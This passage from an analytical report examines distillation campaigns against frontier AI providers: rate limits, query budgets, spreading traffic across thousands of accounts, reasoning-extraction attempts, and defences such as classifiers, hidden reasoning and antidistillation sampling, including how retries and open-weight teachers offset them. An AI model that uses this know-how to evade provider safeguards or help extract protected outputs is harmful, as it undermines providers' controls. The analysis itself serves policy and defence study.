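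The agencies and Lambert therefore disagree less about what the data does than about how easily a developer could replace it. If no other source would do, a small collection of frontier outputs could be essential to a skill that reinforcement learning then develops. If open models or paid experts could supply equally good examples, losing access to frontier outputs would mainly delay the developer and raise its expenses. In several of the experiments described earlier, students learned more from open Chinese models than from stronger proprietary ones, which suggests that replacements exist for at least some skills. Those open models may themselves have learned from American ones, so they may not be independent sources.

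The newsletter Interconnected (not Lambert's Interconnects) reaches a more optimistic conclusion for China from the same gap in the data industry that worries CNAS. Its author visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories in 2026, and one team told him it had tried local data vendors and found the quality poor. He thinks companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot distil because they lack data, but that a data industry is easy to build once there is demand. Losing access to American models would then be "a temporary setback".

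He also expected laboratories inside large technology companies to depend on distillation much less, because they can use data from the rest of the business. In Anthropic's later counts, Alibaba was far ahead of every independent company. The counts show that Alibaba distilled despite having plenty of other data, but they don't refute him, since it may have used Claude heavily without needing it.

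No one has published a comparison of the same commercial model trained with and without the outputs. Anthropic's research comes closest, but the campaigns in its September report range from 400,000 to 151 million exchanges, so it is unclear how many it means when it claims gains from "fewer exchanges". The research also found that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the outputs contain little on those subjects. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat research, told NDTV Profit that the company had also improved its own models through distillation. None of these sources gives enough detail for an outsider to apply the results to Qwen or Kimi.

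The comparison would also have to specify what replaces the missing outputs. If nothing does, it would measure what the data contributed. If the second model is trained on the best available substitute, such as examples from open models, the comparison would measure how much the developer would lose if providers cut it off. The case for restricting access depends on that loss, which could be much smaller than the data's contribution.

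## Which uses could rate limits and query budgets constrain?

A provider can refuse service to a developer once it has identified them. Until then, it can only limit how much each customer uses. OpenAI and Anthropic publish their limits and prices, so one can estimate how long each kind of collection would take a developer who stayed within the limits, and whether tighter limits would help.

### What do the providers allow?

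Both companies sell access through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to a model. They cap the tokens and requests an organisation can send per minute and the amount it can spend per month. Anthropic's *Rate limits* and OpenAI's *Rate limits* each list three standard tiers for paying customers. The table gives the November 2026 figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's Astra, Sol and Terra models.

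| Tier | Monthly spending cap | Tokens per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Start | $500 | 400,000 output, 2 million input |
| Anthropic Build | $1,000 | 1 million output, 5 million input |
| Anthropic Scale | $200,000 | 2 million output, 10 million input |
| OpenAI Build | $500 | 1 million |
| OpenAI Launch | $5,000 | 4 million |
| OpenAI Grow | $200,000 | 40 million |

Anthropic sets much lower limits on its stronger Fable models, between 100,000 and 800,000 output tokens a minute. Customers who need more than the top tier allows negotiate with the company. OpenAI moves customers up automatically, to Launch after $100 in total purchases and to Grow after $500. Anthropic considers usage history and account standing when it assigns tiers, and it may start a new organisation below all three, partly to prevent fraud.

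Rate limits and spending caps have become looser. Willison's blog post *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini rate limit updates* (2025) records that Anthropic's top tier allowed 2 million input tokens a minute in September 2025. The lowest standard tier now allows that much on Opus 5.5. In September 2026, OpenAI still capped monthly spending at $100 for a customer who had paid $5, and by November it had raised that cap to $500. The companies have reported distillation campaigns throughout 2026, but they also have ordinary customers who want more capacity.

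Prices are now close to the $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens assumed so far. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists exactly those prices for GPT-6.2 Sol, and Anthropic's *Pricing* lists $4 and $20 for Opus 5.5. Each company charges $8 and $40 for a stronger model, GPT-6.2 Astra at OpenAI and Claude Fable 5.2 at Anthropic. Anthropic halves its prices for batch requests, which a customer submits in bulk and collects later, so Opus 5.5 in batch also costs $2 and $10. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the same discount.

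For continuous work, the monthly spending cap is a tighter limit than the rate limit, because an account working at full speed would reach the cap long before the end of the month. On Opus 5.5, $500 buys 25 million output tokens, which an account on the Start tier can produce in about an hour. An account on the Scale tier would use up its $200,000 cap in three and a half days, and an OpenAI customer on Grow could spend the same amount on Sol's output in a little over eight hours.

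### How long would each collection take?

Consider an illustrative account that can receive 400,000 output tokens and send 2 million input tokens a minute, and that pays $2 and $10 per million. Leaving the spending cap aside for now, the time for a set of worked solutions is

minutes = requests × output tokens per request ÷ 400,000

At 10,000 output tokens per solution, a thousand solutions take 25 minutes, 59,000 take about a day and a million take about 17 days. Grading requests are mostly input, so the input limit usually determines how long they take. That time, in minutes, is the number of new input tokens divided by 2 million.

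The other rows of the table rest on assumptions about the length of each request:

- The agent-run set has 100,000 runs, as many as Raoof and colleagues used. Each run takes 50 requests, and each request adds 500 tokens of input and 500 of output to the record.
- The preference collection has 60,000 prompts with four responses each. The judge compares every pair in both orders, reading 3,000 tokens and writing 300 each time.
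- Each rubric takes 2,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output.
- The live-graded run has 1,000 updates and 2.05 million attempts, with one grading per attempt. The grader writes 300 tokens and reads either 3,000 tokens (a short answer) or 50,000 (the record of an agent run).

| Use | Requests | Tokens | Cost | Time on one account | Time on a thousand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 worked solutions | 1,000 | 10 million | $100 | 25 minutes | 2 seconds |
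| The 59,000 behind *s1* | 59,000 | 590 million | $5,900 | 1 day | 1.5 minutes |
| 1 million worked solutions | 1 million | 10 billion | $100,000 | 17 days | 25 minutes |
| 100,000 agent runs | 5 million | 128 billion | $50,000 | 4 days | 6 minutes |
| Preference collection | 720,000 | 2.4 billion | $6,500 | 18 hours | 1 minute |
| Rubrics for 20,000 prompts | 20,000 | 80 million | $480 | 1.7 hours | 6 seconds |
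| Live grading, short answers | 2.05 million | 6.8 billion | $18,000 | 2 days | 3 minutes |
| Live grading, agent runs | 2.05 million | 103 billion | $211,000 | 36 days | 51 minutes |

The last column shows only the capacity of a thousand accounts. Collecting a full set would take longer than seconds, because a model needs minutes to write a single long answer and the steps of an agent run have to happen in order. The *s1* row counts only the requests for traces and assumes longer traces than Gemini's, which averaged 3,600 tokens. At that average, the 59,000 traces would take about nine hours.

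The strongest models would cost four times as much, and collecting their outputs would take longer, at least from Anthropic. A million solutions from a Fable model would take 69 days at the lowest tier's limit of 100,000 output tokens a minute.

Agent runs cost less than the full price of their tokens because both companies discount text that the model has recently processed. On Sol and Opus 5.5, a repeated token costs 5 percent of the normal input price, and storing a new one for reuse costs 125 percent. With the discount, a 50-step run costs about 50 cents instead of $2.75. Anthropic also leaves repeated tokens out of its input limit, so 128 billion tokens take only four days.

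The same discount lowers the earlier estimate for grading an agent run on ten separate criteria. The grader reads the record ten times, but the developer pays 1.25 times the normal price for the first reading and 0.05 times for each of the other nine, a total of 1.7 times the normal price of one reading. The input for the illustrative run would then cost about $350,000 instead of $2.05 million. These prices weaken Lambert's objection that live grading is too expensive, although the frontier-scale runs he had in mind are ten to twenty times larger.

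Once the spending cap applies, the number of accounts or their tier matters much more than speed. A customer limited to $500 a month could buy the thousand solutions or the rubrics in one month. The 59,000 traces would take 12 monthly allowances, the agent runs about 100, the million solutions 200, and the live grading of agent runs more than 400. A thousand accounts at that tier could spend $500,000 a month, enough for any row of the table. A single customer on Scale or Grow could buy every row in a month except the last, which exceeds the $200,000 cap by about 5 percent.

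Batch processing avoids most of the remaining constraints from per-minute limits. Anthropic lets an organisation on the lowest standard tier queue 200,000 batch requests, so all 59,000 *s1* questions would fit at once. OpenAI's queue limit counts only input tokens. A 200-token question counts as 200 even if the answer runs to 10,000, so the limit does little to restrict the collection of long solutions.

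### Why do limits per account fail when traffic is spread?

A limit per account fixes the total only if the number of accounts is fixed as well:

query budget = accounts × limit per account

A provider sets the second factor. The reported campaigns had thousands of accounts and used very little of the allowance on each.

| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Requests per account | Per account per day |
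|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies, February report | 16 million | 24,000 | 670 | — |
| Alibaba, 45 days | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 1,150 | 26 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | 400,000 | 1,500 | 270 | 13 |
| Moonshot's forwarded requests, ten days | 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 | 6 |
| Partly Moonshot, two days (OpenAI) | 16,000 | 4,000 | 4 | 2 |

All of these look like ordinary use. The agent runs that Shen and colleagues examined averaged 35 requests each, so a programmer who gave a coding agent two tasks in ten days would have made more requests than the average account in the Moonshot row. The February average of 670 exchanges equals about 19 such tasks. Even at 25,000 tokens per exchange, that is 17 million tokens, which the illustrative account could produce in 42 minutes at its output limit.

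Anthropic would have had to cap each account at about 335 exchanges over the whole campaign to halve the February total. That limit allows fewer than ten coding tasks, so no company could sell a coding agent under it.

A few accounts may have been much busier than average, and a usage limit would have caught them. Z.AI's traffic was probably more concentrated than the others'. Anthropic connected Z.AI to 273 accounts in one ten-day period. If those accounts made the more than 3 million exchanges it counted over ten days in June, they averaged about 1,100 a day each. That is heavy use for one programmer but normal for a small company, and under Opus 5.5's limit of 4,000 requests a minute, an account could send that many in under 20 seconds.

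### What would a limit across linked accounts change?

Anthropic and OpenAI already apply their limits to whole organisations, so a company's employees share one allowance. A provider could also set a shared limit for separate organisations that appear to be working together, though neither company's rate-limit page describes one.

Providers have evidence that could connect accounts. In the traffic it attributed to DeepSeek in February, Anthropic found identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Anthropic also links accounts to determine which ones can reuse saved reasoning. Its *Preserved thinking* explains that on several recent models, only the account that created the reasoning, or an account linked to it, can use it again. Anthropic automatically links accounts in the same parent organisation, or in the same Amazon or Google cloud organisation.

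Suppose a provider applied the top standard cap of $200,000 a month to everything it could trace to one developer. At $2 per million tokens and Lambert's 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have cost $1 million to $2.5 million a month, so the cap would have cut the number of exchanges by 80 to 92 percent. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in July would have cost $240,000 to $600,000, also above the cap. Moonshot's traffic from May to July would have cost $150,000 to $380,000 a month, so the cap might not have affected it. The 16,000 requests that OpenAI counted in July would have cost at most $800.

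A provider that is sure several thousand accounts belong to a rival can close them, and needs a shared limit only when it is less sure. OpenAI was in that position in July, when it found related prompts from more than 15,000 users but could connect only a core group to Moonshot. Pooling all of those users under one allowance would have restricted the campaign without closing the accounts of uninvolved users, though it would have slowed those users down too. Anthropic faces the same difficulty with resellers, whose accounts mix distillation with other customers' requests.

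Providers also have to make the link in time. OpenAI's case lasted two days, and one account could collect a set the size of *s1*'s in one day. For larger collections, the limit would mainly cause delay. With only one illustrative account's capacity and no spending cap, a developer could still collect a million solutions in 17 days. Delay might matter to a developer that wants outputs from the newest model. Anthropic reports that when it released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. But 17 days is short compared with the months between major releases.

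No provider can see all of a developer's traffic. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that the Chinese companies deliberately split their requests across several providers and platforms. The agencies advise American companies to compare activity across model providers, cloud services and resellers. A shared allowance across providers would go further, because competitors would have to agree on how much each customer may buy. It is easier for companies to share evidence about suspicious accounts and then each act on their own.

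### Do identity checks and spending matter more?

Identity checks can limit the number of accounts a developer uses, which usage limits don't do. Suppose a check adds $10 to the cost of each account. For the 24,000 accounts in the February report, the checks would cost $240,000, compared with $300,000 to $800,000 for the exchanges at the earlier rates. For Moonshot's forwarded requests, the checks would cost about $54,000 and the requests only $6,000 to $15,000. The checks add more to the cost of each request when a developer sends fewer requests through each account.

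A developer that responded by using fewer accounts would have to use each one more heavily, which is easier to notice. The agencies recommend watching for accounts with far more use than is normal for their subscription, new accounts that go straight to maximum use, and traffic on the scale of a large company. Identity checks and usage limits are therefore more useful together.

There is little evidence that checks reduce volume. In February, Anthropic said it had strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudulent accounts used most often. Its later counts were much larger, but better detection may explain part of the increase, and the checks covered only some kinds of account. Anthropic has not published how many accounts the checks turned away.

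Checks also do not stop a developer that needs only one account and has a customer willing to vouch for it, although they may help a provider enforce its terms afterwards.

Spending constrains university groups and small companies, which may be unable to afford $100,000 for a million solutions, but it probably doesn't constrain the companies that Anthropic and OpenAI accuse. The most expensive row in the table comes to $211,000, or about $840,000 with the strongest models, which is still a small fraction of what training a commercial model costs. A provider could raise prices until distillation was expensive for everyone, but it would lose ordinary customers first, because a developer collects a dataset once while a business using the model in its products pays every day.

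### Is live grading the easiest use to constrain?

Reinforcement learning with a live grader requires access to the provider's model throughout the run. If the developer loses access halfway through, the run stops unless another grader is ready. Switching graders may also change the scores, since two graders rarely apply a rubric in the same way. A developer who loses access halfway through collecting a dataset can still train on the half already collected.

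The developer can't use slower, discounted service either. OpenAI takes 30 percent off requests if it can take up to two hours to answer, and 40 percent off if it can take up to eight. In the illustrative run, each of the 1,000 updates takes ten minutes and the whole run takes a week. Waiting two hours for the scores in each update would add 83 days, and waiting eight hours would add 333. Batch service is also too slow, so a developer has to pay the standard price and stay within the per-minute limits.

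Those limits are high enough for grading short answers. Grading 2,048 attempts of 3,000 tokens every ten minutes averages about 600,000 input tokens a minute, less than a third of the lowest Opus 5.5 limit. With agent runs of 50,000 tokens, the average rises to 10 million a minute, which is five times the lowest limit and slightly above the Scale tier's. A developer on the lowest tier would need six accounts to handle this volume, and at Opus 5.5's standard prices it would use up their combined $3,000 a month in about 70 minutes.

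The traffic also tends to arrive in bursts, because many attempts finish at about the same time. OpenAI can reject requests when a customer's traffic rises too quickly, even if the customer is within its other limits. As a rule of thumb, a customer sending a million input tokens a minute should increase its traffic by no more than 50 percent every 15 minutes. At that pace, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens a minute would take about an hour and a half. A developer can smooth the bursts by spreading the attempts out, but training then takes longer.

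OpenAI's *Reserved Tier for API Customers* offers enterprise customers guaranteed speed and capacity beyond the normal rate limits, even at peak times. Customers have to buy it through the sales team, who can ask what the capacity is for. OpenAI could refuse to sell it to a suspected rival without inconveniencing anyone else.

A provider has more ways to interfere with live grading by a frontier model than with any other use, but live grading is also the use developers can most easily do without. Shao and colleagues' student model kept about three quarters of its gain with a small local grader. A developer who lost access to live grading could ask for rubrics instead, which cost $480 and take less than two hours for 20,000 prompts.

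### What do tighter limits cost legitimate users?

Request volume alone does not distinguish a distiller from a legitimate customer. If 500 engineers at a software company each give an agent ten tasks a day, and each task takes 50 requests, the company makes 250,000 requests a day, the same as Moonshot's average between May and July. Academic research can reach similar volumes. Shao and colleagues used a small OpenAI model for 5 to 10 million gradings in their run, more than the 3.4 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot in February.

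If Anthropic cut the lowest limit on Opus 5.5 to a tenth of its current level, the change would burden a small company with one account more than a developer with a thousand. The developer could still collect a million solutions in about four hours if spending caps allowed it. The small company would be left with 40,000 output tokens a minute, enough for 20 agents at a time if each writes about 2,000 tokens a minute. It would have to queue further work or pay to move up a tier.

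Stricter rules for new accounts are better targeted, but they also restrict start-ups launching a product and businesses switching from a competitor, because both quickly go from no use to heavy use. Anthropic reduces this problem by automatically raising a new organisation's limits as it builds a history and by letting customers request an increase.

Anthropic has also accepted some burden on legitimate users in its rules on saved reasoning, which are meant to block one extraction technique rather than limit query volume. Anthropic now rejects requests in which a customer has changed the earlier part of a conversation that contains the model's reasoning. Agent developers have good reasons to make such changes, such as shortening a long history or giving the agent different tools, and they may need to rewrite their software. They can instead have the API drop the affected reasoning, but Anthropic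 warns that this can significantly increase output tokens, which customers pay for.

Anthropic applied the rule first to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, because it sees the most distillation-related abuse among new accounts. The rule now covers every account on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. People who use Claude through Anthropic's own applications don't have to change anything, so the burden falls on developers who built their own software. Anthropic does not say how many developers the rule has affected.

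### Can volume limits stop small collections?

To stop someone from collecting a thousand solutions, a limit would have to cut off an account before it received 10 million output tokens. At 25,000 output tokens per agent run, an ordinary programmer doing ten runs a day would reach that limit in 40 days, after 400 runs. A monthly limit at that level would be tolerable for some individuals but too low for a business, and a developer could immediately get around it with a second account. A rate limit also doesn't affect the supply of good prompts, which are the hard part of building a small training set.

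A developer can reuse *s1*'s public questions, and almost anyone who can open an account can afford the $100 for a thousand new traces. A provider might notice that the questions match a known dataset, but it would then be acting on the content of the requests rather than their number.

However, a thousand examples mostly help a student model that already has nearly all of the skill. Collections that add breadth, such as a million solutions or 100,000 agent runs, are large enough for a limit on linked accounts to slow them.

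Query budgets may also constrain the search for a good recipe more than the final collection. Raoof and colleagues' search took up to 950,000 runs. On the assumptions above, these would cost about $470,000 and take one account 41 days, compared with $50,000 and four days for the final 100,000 runs. A developer who had to run every experiment on a proprietary model would reach a limit during the search first. Developers can avoid this by searching with open models, as Raoof and colleagues did, and using proprietary models only for the final collection.

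## Do hidden reasoning and other defences raise the number of requests needed?

Account limits restrict how many requests a developer can make. A provider can also make requests less useful on average, either by refusing those that look like extraction or by returning responses that teach a student model less. The developer then needs more requests for the same result, even if the account limits stay the same.

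Anthropic and OpenAI have concentrated on protecting reasoning traces. Both normally show customers only a summary of them, or nothing, and the distillation campaigns they reported in 2026 tried to recover the full text. Anthropic calls these traces the most valuable kind of data for distillation, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

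### How much less reasoning do distillers get?

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* reported "early evidence" that new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 percent. The figure refers to reasoning tokens. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes Anthropic as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer of them than before.

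Anthropic changed several things at once. Its older models, which have weaker protections, can no longer read reasoning that newer models produced. It uses two classifiers, which are models trained to recognise requests that try to extract reasoning. It also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after a campaign began, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*.

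The claim is hard to convert into a number of requests. If distillers kept sending as many as before, each trace now takes 10 to 100 times as many requests. If they sent fewer, perhaps because they had moved to another provider, part of the fall reflects lower demand. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that Anthropic measured the tokens itself, on its own platform, and that no independent auditor has confirmed the result. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it recognises, and it admits it does not know how long the defences will hold.

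Anthropic reports a false positive rate below 0.1 percent for its classifiers. If that rate applies to single requests and the errors are independent, up to 5 percent of agent runs with 50 requests would be wrongly blocked at least once. The true share is probably lower, because 0.1 percent is an upper limit and errors tend to cluster in certain kinds of work. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests even when Claude produced no answer, so customers may pay for the classifiers' mistakes.

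Charging for blocked requests makes a low success rate expensive. Suppose a blocked request costs one cent and one attempt in 500 succeeds. Each trace then costs 10 cents plus about $5 in failed attempts, so 1,000 traces cost about $5,100 instead of $100. A large company could still pay that, but a million traces would cost about $5.1 million.

Anthropic also says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. At the earlier average of $2 per million tokens, each trillion would have brought in about $2 million.

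In November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reported success rates from an internal test in which automated attackers tried to recover reasoning and adapted to the system's replies. The attackers were built on six models, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). The table also gives the number of requests needed for 1,000 traces, assuming each attempt takes one request and the success rate equals the yield.

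| Reasoning targeted | Success against GPT-6 Astra | Success against GPT-6.2 Astra | Requests for 1,000 traces, before | Requests for 1,000 traces, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0 percent | 0.2 percent | 1,900 | 500,000 |
| From the current request | 22.9 percent | 0.9 percent | 4,400 | 111,000 |

The fall from 54.0 to 0.2 percent is 270-fold, but a developer would use whichever method works better. Collecting 1,000 traces took about 1,900 requests before the change and takes about 111,000 after it, a rise of about 60-fold. Google reported a campaign of about the larger size in February. A million traces would take 111 million requests, fewer than Anthropic attributed to Alibaba between May and July.

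These are rough estimates, because the rates are averages over many attacks and a developer who found one that worked would repeat it. OpenAI also compared a new model with new safeguards against an old model with its original ones, so the test doesn't separate the effect of the safeguards from that of the model. Failed attempts also give the provider evidence. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week and shares signs of extraction with other providers. A developer who needs 60 times as many attempts is therefore more likely to lose its accounts before it finishes.

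### How much does the exact trace add?

OpenAI also measured how much less a student model learns when it sees only what customers see. It fine-tuned two copies of the same pretrained model on a teacher model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One learned from the visible material (final responses, reasoning summaries and records of tool use), while the other had the teacher's exact reasoning traces.

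After SFT, the student with the exact traces usually did better on cybersecurity tests, but most of that advantage disappeared after OpenAI trained both students further with reinforcement learning. OKdiario reports that the student with exact traces stayed ahead only at the largest inference budget (the computing allowed for answering a question) that OpenAI tested, and that the other student did better at smaller budgets. Asianet Newsable says less precisely that the advantage persisted at "higher inference budgets".

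One explanation is that reinforcement learning teaches the student its own way of reasoning, which replaces part of what it would have copied. Hidden reasoning would then hinder a company that is good at reinforcement learning, as Lambert believes the leading Chinese developers are, less than a university group that can only afford SFT. The advantage that remained after reinforcement learning could still be important, since developers let a model think longest on hard tasks such as finding a flaw in a large program. OpenAI concluded that protecting reasoning can limit the transfer of offensive cyber skills. Its results clearly support this for students trained only by SFT, but for students that also had reinforcement learning, they do so only at the highest budget.

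Summaries of the reasoning seem to preserve much of its value. Shen and colleagues' student model gained nothing from agent runs with all the reasoning removed. It had no reinforcement learning afterwards and took a different test from OpenAI's students, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But a provider that shows a helpful summary gives a student more to learn from than a provider that shows only actions and answers.

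Hiding the reasoning trace doesn't affect uses that need only visible outputs, such as preference verdicts, rubrics, tests for programs and live grades. Customers have to receive these outputs in full for the service to be useful, so the numbers of requests given for these uses in earlier sections stay the same unless the provider recognises the developer in some other way.

### Where does a large cut leave the student?

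A hundredfold cut reduces a million examples to 10,000, which is still ten times the size of *s1*'s training set. Whether that matters depends on how much the student was still gaining from the last 990,000. If a score rises by s points for every tenfold increase in examples, then cutting the examples by a factor of c costs

loss = s × log₁₀ c

so a tenfold cut costs s points and a hundredfold cut costs 2s.

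Guha and colleagues trained the same student on 1.2 million, 100,000 and 12,000 solutions, so their results allow a direct check. The table shows how much of the gain from the full set remains after a twelvefold and a hundredfold cut.

| Test | Gain from 1.2 million (points) | Share left at 100,000 (percent) | Share left at 12,000 (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 19.2 | 95 | 69 |
| GPQA Diamond | 29.1 | 91 | 72 |
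| AIME 2024 | 54.0 | 73 | 35 |
| LiveCodeBench | 28.3 | 27 | 16 |

The same hundredfold cut leaves about 70 percent of the gain on MATH and science questions, but only a sixth of the gain in programming. The programming figure at 100,000 examples is low partly because of the dip on easy problems that Guha and colleagues saw at that size. A stronger student than theirs would probably lose less on the easier tests.

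A cut also matters more to a small campaign than to a large one. A tenfold cut to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges between May and July would have left about 15 million, close to the February total for three companies. A hundredfold cut would have left Alibaba with 1.5 million and Xiaomi with 4,000 of its 400,000. These examples apply Anthropic's range to all exchanges, but Anthropic measured only reasoning tokens, and many of the exchanges served other purposes.

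A student model's capabilities depend partly on how many outputs its developer can obtain and partly on the computing power available to train it, according to an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. OpenAI's study suggests that a company with plenty of chips can make up for some missing examples with more reinforcement learning.

### Do altered answers teach less?

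A provider could also change the visible answers so that a student learns less from them. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested nine such defences, with Alibaba's Qwen3-14B as the teacher and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the student. Jiang collected one response to each of 10,000 prompts in mathematics, programming and general instructions, altered the responses and trained the student on them.

Paraphrasing the answers with another model had almost no effect. The student scored 69.4 percent on MATH with the heaviest paraphrasing, against 67.8 percent with no defence. Jiang also replaced some of the answers with plausible wrong ones. When 30 percent of the answers were wrong, the student's score on MT-Bench, which tests conversation, fell from 8.20 to 7.63, while its scores in mathematics and programming hardly changed. Ordinary customers would receive the same wrong answers, so no provider could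 sell such a service.

Only removing the working from the answers had a large effect. The student's MATH score fell to 31.4 percent, but its programming score did not fall. Unlike a bare number, which shows no working, a finished program already shows most of the reasoning a student needs.

Jiang's results are probably weaker evidence about defences than they appear. Jiang divides the student's score with the defence by its score without it, which ignores its score before training. If training raised a student from 66 to 68 percent and a defence removed the whole gain, the ratio would still be 0.97, and the defence would appear to have failed. Something like this may have happened, because Guha and colleagues recorded 70.8 percent on MATH for the same student before any training, more than it scored in Jiang's test after learning from undefended answers. The two tests may differ in details,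 but if the student gained little from the teacher, no defence could have removed much. The 31.4 percent score after training on bare answers is also well below the untrained score, so those answers seem to have taught the student to skip its working, and a developer who noticed would discard them.

It also matters that Jiang's attacker is simple, asking each question once and training on whatever comes back. Libon and colleagues argue that a defence can be judged only against stated query and data budgets and a description of what the service lets customers send and receive. They tested antidistillation sampling, which makes the teacher favour words estimated to harm a student. Its developers had reported that student accuracy fell by about 40 percent when the teacher's fell by 20 percent.

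Libon and colleagues fixed the data budget at 5,231 school mathematics problems and varied the number of queries from one to four times that. The student's accuracy rose steadily with the number of queries. At the three mildest settings of the defence, twice as many queries as problems restored almost all of the accuracy the student would have had without the defence. The defence made the teacher wrong more often, and extra queries let the developer replace the wrong answers.

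An ordinary customer would also retry after a wrong answer. If a defence reduces a teacher's accuracy to 70 percent and each attempt is independent, a customer who needs a correct answer has to ask 1.4 times on average. Libon and colleagues propose allowing the developer at least as many retries when testing a defence, because a provider can't refuse retries to a developer it hasn't identified without refusing them to everyone. At the stronger settings, allowing that many retries restored nearly all of the student's accuracy.

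Likewise, at OpenAI's rate of 0.2 percent, a developer with 1,000 attempts would expect two traces, while one with 5 million would expect 10,000. The defence would stop the small developer but not the large one.

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence against developers who use many accounts. A language model uses random numbers to help choose each word. The defence sets those numbers according to the question's meaning and how many similar questions the account has already asked. Each account sees normal, varied answers, but if two accounts ask the same question for the first time, they receive the same answer, so the second request adds nothing to a training set.

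In the simplest version, which ignores differences between questions, the student's error from having limited data shrinks with the number of requests per account and no longer with the total:

error ∝ 1 ÷ √(accounts × requests per account) without the defence

error ∝ 1 ÷ √(requests per account) with it

A developer with 1,000 accounts sending 100 requests each would learn as if it had 100 answers instead of 100,000, and its error would be about 32 times larger. Diao and colleagues also tested a version for real questions, with a large Alibaba model as the teacher, and report that the students did worse in mathematics and programming.

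The effect on a real campaign would be much smaller than the formula suggests. Two different mathematics problems still get different solutions even if the random numbers match, and *s1* used only one trace per question. The defence should make repeated answers to the same or similar questions less useful, which matters most to a developer with few good prompts. It would also make account limits more effective, because the developer would have to send more requests through each account to get fresh answers.

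### Can a rival use open models or bought conversations instead?

Providers cannot take back the outputs that developers collected before the new defences. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that teams can reuse such answers, according to Clubic's *Privée de puces NVIDIA, la Chine fait travailler ChatGPT et Claude*. The answers become less useful as student models learn to solve the problems they cover and newer teacher models appear.

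A developer can get new outputs from an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. These models show their full reasoning, and no provider can enforce terms on their use by closing an account. Raoof and colleagues found that for some skills, training on open-weight models' outputs already works better than training on outputs from the strongest proprietary models. When providers hide reasoning, their own models' outputs become less useful for training, which makes open-weight models a relatively better source.

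A developer who switches to an open-weight teacher mainly loses worked solutions to problems that only the strongest closed models can solve. The developer also has to run the teacher or pay someone else to do so. Running it takes chips that Chinese developers are short of, but paying for an open-weight model is cheap, at 9 cents per agent run in Shen and colleagues' work.

Open-weight models can also pass on abilities that came from proprietary ones. According to The Tribune, Anthropic says Z.AI extracted cyber skills from leading American models to develop GLM-5.3, which a US government centre assessed as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. If Anthropic is right, other developers can now train on GLM-5.3's outputs to gain those skills without sending any requests to an American company. Defences on Claude or GPT can slow future extraction, but they don't affect models already released.

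A developer who buys conversation logs makes no requests, but the logs omit any reasoning the service hid from the customer, and the developer can't choose the questions. Gudibande and colleagues trained student models largely on conversations that users had shared, and the models learned ChatGPT's style but not its abilities. Recent logs of coding agents, however, contain far more than ordinary chat.

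Logs may also contain false material. Libon and colleagues cite leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which showed that the service sometimes adds descriptions of tools that don't exist. A student model trained on these logs could learn to call those tools.

The questions in the logs are useful even without good answers, because a developer could give them to an open-weight teacher and get answers with full reasoning, limited only by that teacher's ability.
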